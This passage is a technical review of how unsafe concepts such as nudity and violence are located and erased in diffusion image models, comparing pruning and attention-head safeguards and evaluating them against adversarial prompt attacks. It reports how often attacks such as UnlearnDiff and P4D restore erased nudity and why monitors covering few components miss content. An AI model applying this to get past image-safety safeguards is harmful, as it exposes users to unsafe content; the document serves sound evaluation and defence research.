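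Causal tracing and ablation can give different results even when both are correct. If two layers each carry a full copy of a concept, restoring either one brings the concept back, but removing only one has no effect. If the concept needs both layers, removing either one destroys it, and both must be restored to bring it back. Causal tracing found no strong causal states in DeepFloyd, possibly because several layers have to work together.

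### Blocks in diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in whole transformer blocks. They tested PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). Their prompts cover the styles of 1,108 artists and smaller sets of celebrities, places, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe subjects. The unsafe set has 50 subjects, including nudity and blood.

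For text token j and image token i, they calculate the contribution of a block as

cont(i, j) = ‖Σ aʰᵢⱼ · vʰⱼ Wʰₒ‖, summed over all heads h

where a is the attention weight, v is the value vector and Wₒ is the head's output matrix. The formula includes the values that HRVs and sensitivity scores leave out. Zarei and colleagues average the result over image tokens, prompts and seeds, and rank the blocks.

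They then test the top K blocks by giving them "a character walking through a desert" while the rest of the model receives "the Batman walking through a desert". For unsafe subjects, the replacement is "a person". This is gentler than setting attention to zero because the blocks still receive a normal sentence. The replacement also keeps a person in the prompt, so the test measures the effect on nudity or violence rather than on the presence of a human figure.

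In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80 percent of the artists. Picasso's style usually required changing six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, changing two blocks noticeably reduced the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while knowledge of animals was spread across more blocks. Knowledge was more concentrated in SANA than in PixArt-α.

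The block counts for FLUX may understate how many blocks are affected. PixArt-α gives every block the same text vectors, so changing one block's input doesn't change the text the others receive. In FLUX, each block passes its updated text vectors to the next. If an early block receives "a character", later blocks may receive text vectors that no longer refer to Batman, unless the program restores the originals. Zarei and colleagues describe no such step, so altering two blocks could change the text that many others receive.

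They also compared their ranking with a search through all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, including windows that wrap around from the last block to the first. Changing their top six blocks lowered the style similarity score from 0.8481 to 0.7781, and changing the best window lowered it to 0.7669. The ranking found a good set of blocks, though not the best one. Zarei and colleagues don't report the average score for the 28 windows, which would serve as a control by showing how much style disappears when the window is chosen arbitrarily.

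### Few weights in many layers

Basu and colleagues found that knowledge is dispersed, and CAD erased objects by removing a tiny share of the weights. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Basu and colleagues used causal tracing, which measures how a concept is distributed over layers, while CAD measures how many weights must be removed to erase it.

In a hypothetical model with 16 feed-forward layers of one million weights each, a concept might rely on 1,000 weights in every layer. CAD could erase the concept by removing those 16,000 weights, which are only 0.1 percent of the feed-forward weights. But each layer contains only a sixteenth of the relevant weights, so restoring a single layer would bring back little of the concept, and a researcher using causal tracing would conclude that it is dispersed.

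Both results would be correct, but neither would identify a single place where the model stores the concept. It is also useful to report which layers contain the weights, along with the number of weights. If all 16,000 were in one layer, an engineer could retrain only that layer.

### From a successful edit to a location

Many studies treat a successful edit as evidence of where a model stores a concept. The argument has three premises:

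1. A score selects a small set of components for the concept.
2. Editing these components changes the concept in the expected way and leaves most other content alone.
3. Such an edit would probably fail if the model stored the concept elsewhere.

These premises imply that the model probably stores the concept in the selected components. Researchers usually test the first two premises and assume the third. To test the third, they would have to make equally good edits to other components and check whether those edits fail.

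Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this with a language model, Alpaca-7B, starting from an earlier method for making it answer more truthfully. That method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and selects the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. During generation, it adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head. The vector points from the average false answer towards the average true one.

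The evidence for these 16 heads looked strong at first. Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

Next, they trained the best edit they could find for a given set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. In each layer the edit has the form

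r′ = r + ⟨a, o⟩ · Wb

where r is the layer's original output, o contains the outputs of its 32 heads, and W is the matrix that projects them back into the model. Training finds the vectors a and b, and b can be nonzero only for the chosen heads.

With this edit, the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction on the heads. But random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

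The third premise therefore fails in this case. Editing the selected heads worked, but so did editing random heads, which nobody had reason to associate with truthfulness. The random heads had looked worse in the first test because the method used the same activations to select heads and to design the edit, so a head with a poor probe would also have received a poor edit.

The single-head result is slightly less extreme than it sounds. The edit is applied to only one head because b is restricted to the chosen heads, but a is unrestricted, so the strength of the edit, ⟨a, o⟩, can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. Repeating the test with a constant strength would show how much this dependence matters.

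In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found that causal tracing did not predict which layer of a language model would be best to edit to change a stored fact. They also pointed out that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, whether the edit had to be at that location, or whether another location would have been better.

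Studies of image models address some of these points. Weakening heads in order of rank shows that higher-ranked heads have more effect than lower-ranked ones, and the window search in PixArt-α found a slightly better place to intervene than the ranking did. It is less clear whether a trained edit has to be in the selected place. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles by fine-tuning five of the 28 blocks in PixArt-α, with results comparable to fine-tuning the whole model and about 30 percent less memory. They did not compare this with fine-tuning five random blocks, so their result supports the method as an efficient way to edit but provides little evidence about where the styles are.

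### Memorised pictures

*Finding DoRI* (2025) raises a similar doubt about memorisation in image models, where a model reproduces a picture from its training data. Some methods try to prevent this by pruning the weights thought to be responsible. *Finding DoRI* reports that these methods fail to remove the memorised pictures, at least without harming overall image quality.

The paper gives three further reasons to doubt that a memorised picture has a definite location. Text vectors that trigger the same picture are widely scattered. These vectors can also produce quite different activations inside the model. And two pruning methods select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture. Fine-tuning that doesn't assume a location removed the pictures more robustly.

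This test differs from Wang and Veitch's because it does not compare the best possible edits at selected and random places. A memorised picture is also much more specific than a concept such as nudity, which appears in many pictures and might have a more stable set of components. But the argument from disagreement between pruning methods also applies to concepts. If ConceptPrune and CAD selected mostly different weights for nudity and both removed it, neither set could be the only place where the model stores the concept.

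### Fixed ablation and trained edits

Defenders of the ablation studies can reply that setting a head's contribution to zero is stronger evidence than a trained edit. A trained edit contains information about the goal, so it can make a head do something it never did before. That would explain why editing random heads could make Alpaca-7B more truthful. Zeroing adds no such information, so if the nudity disappears and the rest of the picture stays intact, the head probably supplied something needed to generate the nudity.

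This reply works for Zhang and colleagues' suppression of a single word and for Shi and colleagues' comparison, in which suppressing a random set of sparse features left most of the nudity in place. It works less well for ordered weakening, since a factor of −2 also pushes against the concept. It does not work for SafeRoPE or the fine-tuning of selected blocks, because both rely on trained changes.

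Fixed ablation can still repeat the error in the first truthfulness test, where the choice of heads also determined the quality of the edit. Zhang and colleagues select heads by their attention to "nude" and then remove that attention. Low-ranked heads barely attend to the word, so the ablation removes almost nothing from them, and they will look unimportant whether or not they matter. The matched control would correct this by making the interventions equally large.

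If ablating a single head has no effect on the concept, that is weak evidence that the head isn't involved, because other heads may carry the same content. Ablating heads in groups is more reliable.

An engineer who only wants to block nudity can use an edit that works, even if the same edit would work in random heads. But Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring a behaviour through a few heads requires those heads to be necessary for it, and ideally the only ones that can produce it. If FLUX.1 can draw a nude figure without the 14 most sensitive heads, a monitor that covers only those heads will sometimes miss the nudity.

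## Prompts that do not name the unsafe concept

Researchers usually select attention heads and neurons with prompts that name the concept, so the components they find may respond only to the word. Indirect prompts, which lead to unsafe images without naming the concept, are a strong test of this. If a component still responds to them, and altering it removes the unsafe content, it must do more than detect the word. Such prompts also matter in practice. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) warns that models can produce nudity and graphic violence that a prompt only implies. *SAGE* (2025) argues that existing erasure methods treat an unsafe concept as a fixed word and so fail to remove the wider concept.

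Some indirect prompts are better tests than others. "A cowboy on a horse" usually produces a hat, although the attention map has no column for "hat". A head that represents hats should still act on the image tokens where the hat appears. However, CLIP learned from captions, so its vector for "cowboy" may already include information about hats. "A dog with an upturned bowl on its head" is a harder test because the picture may look like a dog in a hat, but the text encoder is less likely to encode a hat.

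Adversarial prompts, which people or programs devise to bring back content that a safeguard should block, are an imperfect test of whether a head responds to an unsafe concept that the prompt doesn't name. Some still contain explicit words. Others look like nonsense but, according to *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keep the prohibited meaning in the text encoder's vectors. A head that receives those vectors may respond just as it does to the explicit word, which would show only that its response doesn't depend on the spelling.

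### Neurons that become active again

The most direct evidence about single neurons comes from *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, in which Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) studied why erased concepts return under adversarial prompts. The neurons they studied are channels in the convolutional blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each channel produces a map of values over the image.

To find the neurons for a concept, they ran the same prompts through the original model and through a copy from which ESD had erased the concept. If z is a neuron's map in the original model and z̃ its map in the erased one, the score is

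ρ = average of (‖z‖₁ − ‖z̃‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in the map. In each of 22 layers, the five neurons with the largest drop count as concept neurons. The researchers then measured how much each neuron in the erased model changes when an adversarial prompt replaces the ordinary one:

δ = average of ‖z̃(ordinary) − z̃(adversarial)‖₁

The researchers used 104 pairs of prompts for nudity, 42 for Van Gogh's style and 39 for churches. For all three, the concept neurons had higher δ values than the other neurons at every denoising step examined. In the example images, certain neurons are active in the original model, inactive after ESD erases the concept, and active again when an adversarial prompt brings it back, so ESD evidently left these neurons functional.

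The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than the pictures, because neither score corrects for the usual size of a neuron's values. Here are two invented neurons whose values rise and fall together across the map:

| Neuron | Original model | Erased model | Erased model, adversarial prompt | ρ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Both neurons lose 60 percent of their activity and regain half of what they lost. Neuron A has ten times the score on both measures only because its values are larger. Dividing each change by the neuron's activity in the original model would remove this effect.

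The reactivation could also be a result of the nudity in the picture rather than its cause. Once a body begins to appear, any neuron that responds to bodies will become active. This would still mean that the neuron responds to more than the words in the prompt, but it wouldn't show that the neuron is necessary for generating the body.

Yang and colleagues tested this by zeroing the top concept neuron in each layer of the erased model. Nudity then returned less often on both ordinary and adversarial prompts, so these neurons contribute to its return. Zeroing them also made ordinary pictures worse, raising FID on COCO captions from 14.3 to 17.3. They suspect that the neurons serve other concepts too. They also caution that the choice of neurons may depend on which erased model is used for comparison, and describe their selection method as an exploratory tool.

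Their main method therefore prunes single weights. It learns which weights to zero by minimising ESD's training loss and removes about 0.001 percent of the weights. On ordinary prompts for nudity, ESD succeeded 80 percent of the time and the pruned model 95 percent. Against UnlearnDiff, a program that searches for adversarial prompts, ESD's success rate fell to 40 percent and the pruned model's to 86 percent. The concept neurons were also less sensitive in the pruned model.

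Robustness also improved when Yang and colleagues combined ESD with pruning the smallest 10 percent of weights, a criterion unrelated to nudity. Some of the benefit must therefore come from pruning in general, so the improvement alone does not confirm that the method found the right weights. The choice of weights probably matters too, because the learned selection did best while removing far fewer of them.

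### Pruned weights under attack

Later studies of located weights have mostly counted generated images instead of tracking individual neurons. ConceptPrune and CAD both set their selected weights to zero. No prompt can reactivate a zeroed weight, so these methods should resist adversarial prompts if the model cannot generate the concept without those weights.

Chavhan and colleagues claim that ConceptPrune is robust to several kinds of attack. They tested it on two fixed sets of prompts, from MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, and against UnlearnDiff. Nguyen and colleagues later ran similar tests on both methods and added P4D, another program that searches for adversarial prompts. Both programs use the internals of the particular model they attack. The results for nudity are:

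| Test | ConceptPrune, Chavhan and colleagues | ConceptPrune, Nguyen and colleagues | CAD, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA: reduction in nudity | 95.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell: reduction in nudity | 85.2% | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| UnlearnDiff: attack success | 64.8% | 78% | 68% |
| P4D: attack success | not tested | 76% | 69% |

The pruned models withstand most of the fixed prompts, although ConceptPrune still leaves 83 of 414 detections on Ring-A-Bell. Attacks fitted to the pruned model succeed about two thirds to three quarters of the time. ConceptPrune did better than the other methods that Chavhan and colleagues tested, so their claim that it is robust holds as a comparison, but it is misleading if readers take "robust" to mean that the nudity rarely comes back.

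The two papers' results for objects differ widely. UnlearnDiff brought back parachutes in 34 percent of Chavhan and colleagues' trials with ConceptPrune, but in 92 percent of Nguyen and colleagues'. For churches, the figures are 22 and 76 percent. As with ordinary prompts, the model version or the unexplained setting may account for much of the gap. With CAD, parachutes returned in 56 percent of trials and churches in 48 percent.

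Nguyen and colleagues see the results as further support for their hypothesis that a small number of weights hold a concept and that a model without those weights will not generate it. The fixed sets support this to some extent. But an attack succeeds 68 percent of the time, so the pruned model can clearly still generate nudity, and pruning has only stopped the usual prompts from working.

### Heads selected with explicit words

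Zhang and colleagues built the nudity reference for their safeguard from explicit keywords, then tested it on prompts that may not contain any. On explicit prompts its risk rate was 45.9 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for the next best, an erasure method called EA. On four further sets, the risk rates in percent are:

| Prompt set | Number of prompts | Keyword filter | Best competing method | Safeguard |
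|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 931 | 97.1 | 50.7 | 40.9 |
| MMA | 1,000 | 100.0 | 36.1 | 28.3 |
| UnlearnDiff | 142 | 96.2 | 61.8 | 59.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 80 | 32.2 | 97.3 | 69.2 |

The keyword filter blocks prompts that contain a word from a list, so it can be used to measure how indirect each set of prompts is. On I2P, the filter removes almost none of the nudity and the safeguard removes more than half, so the heads must respond to more than the listed words. They could still be responding to related words such as "body" and "skin".

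On Ring-A-Bell, the filter works better than the safeguard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts combine so many explicit terms that suppressing some of them is not enough. Most of these prompts name the concept, so the set provides little evidence about indirect prompts.

MMA is also a weaker test than its size suggests. The same project produced the prompts and the keyword list, which explains why the filter catches nothing. It developed the prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they may not work as well on FLUX.1. All the percentages in this test are consistent with an original count of 166 detections, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted 1,941 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA's prompts. Different detector settings may explain part of this gap.

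For prompts that spread the unsafe meaning over several ambiguous words, the safeguard adjusts its basic risk score separately in each head. In head k, the adjusted score is

risk = cos(v, unsafe) − βₖ · cos(v, nearest safe), with βₖ = 1 − max(0, ŝₖ)

where ŝₖ is the head's extra sensitivity to the unsafe concept, and βₖ = 1 gives the basic score. The safeguard multiplies a positive risk by a strength α, normally 50, and subtracts the result from the token's attention scores before the softmax.

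Suppose an ambiguous word has similarities of 0.80 and 0.84. Its basic score is −0.04, so the safeguard does not change its weight, however large α is. In a head with ŝₖ = 0.1, the adjusted score is 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.044. The safeguard subtracts 50 × 0.044 = 2.2, which reduces the word's weight relative to the other tokens to about a ninth of its original value.

On explicit prompts, raising α from 30 to 300 lowered the risk rate from 77.5 to 56.8 percent without the adjustment and from 63.1 to 29.7 percent with it. At its normal strength, the adjusted safeguard had a risk rate of 45.9 percent, which is lower than the unadjusted safeguard's rate at six times that strength. Many of the remaining failures without the adjustment probably involve words that the safeguard never flags. However, the adjustment also makes the safeguard more likely to intervene, which might lower the risk rate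 regardless of which heads it favoured. Giving the same values of βₖ to randomly chosen heads would show how much the choice of heads contributes.

The safeguard also reduced other harmful content. On 1,000 prompts from a public benchmark, it cut the risk rate to 33.4 percent for blood, 52.3 percent for horror, 35.2 percent for weapons and 22.7 percent for drugs, while no competing method got below 75 percent in any category. On Qwen-Image, another diffusion transformer, it cut the risk rate for sexual prompts to 38.0 percent. The procedure can therefore work on a second model with its own set of heads, but Zhang and colleagues report no results for adversarial prompts on Qwen-Image.

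### Visual stand-ins

Huang and colleagues study prompts like the one with the bowl, which describe something harmless in ordinary language but produce a picture that resembles unsafe content. They call these prompts visual synonyms and, unlike the other researchers, use them to select the heads.

They start with a plain prompt that names the concept, which they call the anchor. For each head they take the vector it adds to the image features, written vₘ, and compute

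S = cos(vₘ(prompt), vₘ(anchor))

The vector vₘ includes the values as well as the attention weights, so it avoids a weakness of scores based on attention maps alone. A logistic regression then uses these similarities to separate visual stand-ins from harmless prompts, and a penalty pushes most of its coefficients to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 10 percent of the heads account for nearly 70 percent of the resulting importance for violence.

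That concentration is partly a product of the method. When two heads carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, so a dropped head may be as capable of producing the content as a selected one.

The similarities between prompts, measured across whole layers, also change during generation. The stand-ins resemble harmless prompts at first, then become more like prompts that ask for the unsafe content more openly in the middle steps. The text stays the same throughout, so a response to the words could not easily produce this change. By contrast, the attention head vectors of Zhang and colleagues identify object names best at the first step, before there is any picture.

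Huang and colleagues then ranked generated pictures by how strongly each head responded, took the 20 strongest responses for each of five heads, and counted how many came from unsafe pictures:

| Prompts mixed with harmless ones | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins for violence | 96 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
| Stand-ins for nudity | 100 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| I2P, violence | 100 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
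| I2P, nudity | 100 of 100 | 63 of 100 |

(The paper's text gives 96 instead of 100 for the nudity stand-ins.) The I2P prompts played no part in selecting the heads, so this is good evidence that the same heads respond to different kinds of prompts for the same content. The top head for violence also responded strongly to Ring-A-Bell prompts. But the count covers only each head's strongest responses, so a head that did not respond to most unsafe prompts could still score 100 percent if it responded very strongly to 20 of them.

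The heads might also respond to a colour or texture that the stand-ins share with the anchor. Harmless pictures with the same colour or texture can test this, and Huang and colleagues report that their safeguard leaves such pictures intact. This supports the view that the heads respond to something more specific than colour or texture, although the safeguard's success also depends on how strongly it intervenes.

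The safeguard, also called AEGIS, changes each selected head's vector to

vₘ − α · ω · ‖vₘ‖ · â

where â is the anchor's direction and ω rises from 0 to 1 as the similarity increases. Take a head with the vector (3, 4) and an anchor direction of (1, 0), and let α and ω both be 1. Removing the anchor's part would give (0, 4). AEGIS subtracts 5 from the first entry, which gives (−2, 4) and pushes the head past zero. Huang and colleagues say that simple removal can leave the harmful content in place. As with Park and colleagues' factor of −2, the result therefore shows that these heads can override the content, not that the content depends on them.

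For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they report these shares of flagged pictures, in percent:

| Method | Stand-ins | I2P | MMA | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 45 | 73 | 94 |
| ESD | 80 | 39 | 58 | 96 |
| SAeUron | 70 | 11 | 58 | 64 |
| ConceptPrune | 11 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| CAD | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| AEGIS | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

AEGIS has the lowest rate for stand-ins, but it is also the only method here that used them in its selection. ConceptPrune and CAD used explicit prompts, yet they also removed most of the nudity from pictures generated with stand-ins, so the weights they found must do more than process the word "naked". This result is more surprising, because Huang and colleagues argue that methods which locate components with explicit prompts may miss the ones that stand-ins activate.

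These results call for caution because ConceptPrune was apparently run with the top 2 percent of weights in each row, twice the share that Chavhan and colleagues used for nudity. Huang and colleagues also describe CAD as suppressing attention heads, whereas the published method removes single weights. Pruning an equal number of random weights would show whether the choice of weights matters. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the CLIP score on ordinary captions barely changed for either method.

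AEGIS also reduced violent stand-ins from 65 percent to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Huang and colleagues report that it works on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1, though they had to search for the heads again in each model.

### What the risk counts measure

A risk rate of 45.9 percent does not mean that 45.9 percent of the pictures are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues define it by the number of risky pictures, but their figures for explicit prompts fit a count of body parts, with 111 detections from 100 prompts in the original model. Of these, 49 are bellies, armpits and feet. The percentages convert to the following counts:

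| Detections | Original model | EA | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts and buttocks | 62 | 30 | 24 |
| Bellies, armpits and feet | 49 | 38 | 27 |
| Total | 111 | 68 | 51 |

There are 17 fewer detections with the safeguard than with EA, but 11 of those 17 are of body parts that many policies would allow. The safeguard's lead narrows when only breasts and buttocks are counted, with a risk rate of 39 percent against 48 percent for EA. On Qwen-Image, total detections fall from 92 to 35, and detections of breasts fall from 37 to 9.

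Zhang and colleagues warn that sexual explicitness depends on context and that the rates are only proxies. As a check, they asked three people to rate the pictures from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (clearly explicit). The average was 3.70 for the original model, 2.84 for EA and 2.39 for the safeguard, which is still well above 1. The raters largely agreed, and their average ratings put the three in the same order as the detector did.

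The confidence threshold can greatly change a result. Huang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for NudeNet's detections, and Zhang and colleagues use 0.7. If ten pictures have a confidence of 0.8 before an intervention, and afterwards five have 0.6 and five have 0.3, the intervention appears to make all ten safe at a threshold of 0.7 but only five at 0.5. An intervention that only blurs a body could produce this pattern, so a paper would do better to report results at several thresholds.

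A risk rate compares a model with its own earlier output and can exceed 100 percent, as it did for several methods on Ring-A-Bell. Huang and colleagues instead report the share of all pictures that the detector flags, so their 2 percent on I2P is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 40.9 percent. The two papers also use different models and label the prompts differently, with I2P counted as "explicit" in one and "adversarial" in the other.

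Detector errors are especially hard to judge with stand-ins, because the pictures may show something harmless that only looks unsafe. For violence, Huang and colleagues use a CLIP-based classifier, which flagged 65 percent of the original model's pictures. If some of these are false alarms, a safeguard could improve its score by changing how harmless things look. Human raters who see the pictures without the prompts could judge how many show violence.

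### Three explanations for a failure

When a model still generates an unsafe picture after an intervention, the researcher may have found the wrong components, other components may have replaced them, or the intervention may have been too weak. The evidence suggests that the explanation differs between methods.

Some neurons became active again after ESD, which suggests that the erasure was weak and had reduced their activity without disabling them. Weak suppression also explains some failures of Zhang and colleagues' safeguard, because a larger α reduced the risk rate further. However, stronger suppression did more damage to harmless pictures, so a lower risk rate at a very high α could partly reflect damage to the model. The safeguard can also fail because it doesn't flag a word, even if it monitors the right heads.

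ConceptPrune and CAD set the selected weights to zero, so suppressing individual weights too weakly can't explain their failures. The selections included at least some of the relevant weights, because removing them eliminated most of the nudity on ordinary prompts and, in Huang and colleagues' tests, on stand-ins. The most plausible explanations are that other weights replace the removed ones or that the selections included too few of the relevant weights. CAD is particularly likely to miss weights that can replace each other.

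Repeating the search on the pruned model, using the adversarial prompts that succeeded, would help decide between these possibilities. If the new list contained weights that had ranked just below the original cut-off, the first selection was probably too small. If it contained weights that had scored close to zero in the first search, other parts of the model had probably taken over. The researcher would then have to remove the new weights and attack the model again, using the removal of an equally large random set of weights as a control.
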